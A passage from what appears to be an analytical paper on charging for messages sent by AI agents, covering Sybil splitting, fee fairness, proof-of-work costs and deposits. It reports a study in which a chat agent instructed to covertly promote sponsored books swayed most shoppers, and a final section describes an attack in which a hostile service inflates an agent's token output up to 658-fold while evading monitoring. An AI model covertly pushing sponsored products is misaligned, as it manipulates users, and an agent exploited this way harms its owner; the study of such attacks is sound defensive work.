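A charge on unrequested messages would not apply to persuasion in conversations that the shopper starts. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When a search engine ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people picked one. When a chat agent was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, the figure was still 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. If a sale is worth $2 to the sponsor, the agent's persuasion earns the sponsor about 78 cents more per conversation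 than search placement does.

### Charges that rise with each message

A platform might try to spare occasional senders by raising the price with each message from the same account. If the first message costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on, ten messages cost 55 cents and 1,000 cost $5,005.

This rewards a sender for splitting its messages across identities. The same 1,000 messages cost $55 when 100 free accounts send ten each, and $10 when 1,000 accounts send one each. An honest company that sends everything under its own name pays 500 times as much as a spammer that opens a new account for each message.

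A price on accounts limits the saving. Let c be the step by which the price rises and E the cost of an account. A sender that chooses the cheapest number of accounts pays about

√(2cE) + c/2

per message, however many it sends. With c at 1 cent and E at $1, this comes to 14.6 cents. The best plan for 1,000 messages uses about 71 accounts and costs $146. Splitting therefore turns the rising charge back into a flat one for anyone willing to manage many accounts, and only senders that keep to one account face the steep part of the scale.

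A price that rises with a server's total traffic, like the one in the section on Sybil attacks, gives senders no reason to split their messages across several identities, but occasional senders pay the higher price too.

### An equal price and unequal owners

Even a flat charge favors people with more money. Suppose a job application costs $1 to send and has a 1 in 200 chance of success. An applicant with $50 to spend can send 50 and has a 22% chance of at least one offer. An equally qualified applicant with $500 can send 500 and has a 92% chance. The employer receives fewer applications, but the charge has selected partly for money. Making applications free would not simply give both applicants a 92% chance, because it would also bring in more competitors.

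Whether a sender will pay a fee depends on how much the message matters to them and how much money they have. A receiver that treats payment as a sign of importance cannot tell how much each factor contributed. For example, a tenant with little money may badly need a reply from a landlord and still decline to pay $5 for one.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to attempt many tasks that people would otherwise never try, because each attempt costs so little. A charge would fall hardest on these attempts. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, though they also warn that it could strengthen those who already have the most resources. With a price on every message, AI persuasion would be less likely to help the smaller groups.

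Requiring computation instead of money does not make the burden more equal. The table shows this for a Hashcash stamp that takes about a billion attempts (k = 30). It uses the hashing speeds and electricity price from earlier sections, and an assumed 15-watt increase in a laptop's power use while it works on the puzzle.

| Machine | Time per stamp | Electricity per stamp |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 graphics card | 0.04 seconds | 0.00009 cents |
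| Laptop with a typical browser | 36 minutes | 0.13 cents |

The laptop's owner pays about 1,400 times as much for electricity and also waits longer. A cash fee would at least charge both users the same amount.

Free allowances are the simplest reply to this objection. If everyone can send 20 free messages a month and then pays 5 cents for each additional one, most households never pay, while a mailing of a million costs almost $50,000. The platform needs some way to prevent one party from collecting many allowances. The ten-message scheme from the start of this section also fits within a single allowance, so the allowance removes whatever small obstacle the fee posed to targeted manipulation.

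Refundable deposits favour senders with more money to tie up. With a $1 deposit that the platform holds for a week, an agent with $10 can write to ten strangers a week and an agent with $1,000 can write to 1,000. The agent with $10 also loses a tenth of its funds whenever a receiver keeps a deposit unfairly.

Receivers that set their own charge can waive it if they want to hear from people without money, but those in greatest demand have an incentive not to. An investor might charge $50 to read a proposal and exempt people they already know, so founders with neither money nor connections would have to pay the full price.

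### Running up another agent's bill

When an owner pays for everything an agent reads and writes, others can harm the owner by making the agent do unnecessary work. They don't have to persuade the agent of anything false or take money from it directly.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this loss can be. It tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 in a simulator, where agents dealt with a hostile outside service. The agents' output rose about 65-fold in the mildest case and 658-fold in the worst, from 87 text tokens per request to 57,255. At $10 per million tokens, the worst case would raise the cost of a request from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents.

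The agents still finished nearly all their tasks. One model succeeded on 96% of one set of tasks, compared with 98% without the attack, so an owner who checked only the answers would probably not notice the attack until the bill came. The usual monitoring tools rarely raised an alarm. The experiment did not test commercial agents in ordinary use, which may have limits that the simulator lacked.

An attack of this size could silence an agent with a small balance, though one with a rich owner would keep operating. Some iLands agents start with $3 worth of credits, and five requests at 57 cents each would use up nearly all of them. A competitor could therefore use a charge meant for spammers to force an honest seller out of the market.

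A fee that the other party pays to the agent's owner would cover the loss only if it were as large as the extra cost. A spending limit on each task is more practical. If the owner caps a request at ten times its normal cost, the worst case above costs 0.9 cents instead of 57. But the agent then stops before finishing, so the attacker can still prevent it from doing its job. Owners with little money have to set lower limits, so their agents will also stop sooner on honest tasks that turn out to be hard.
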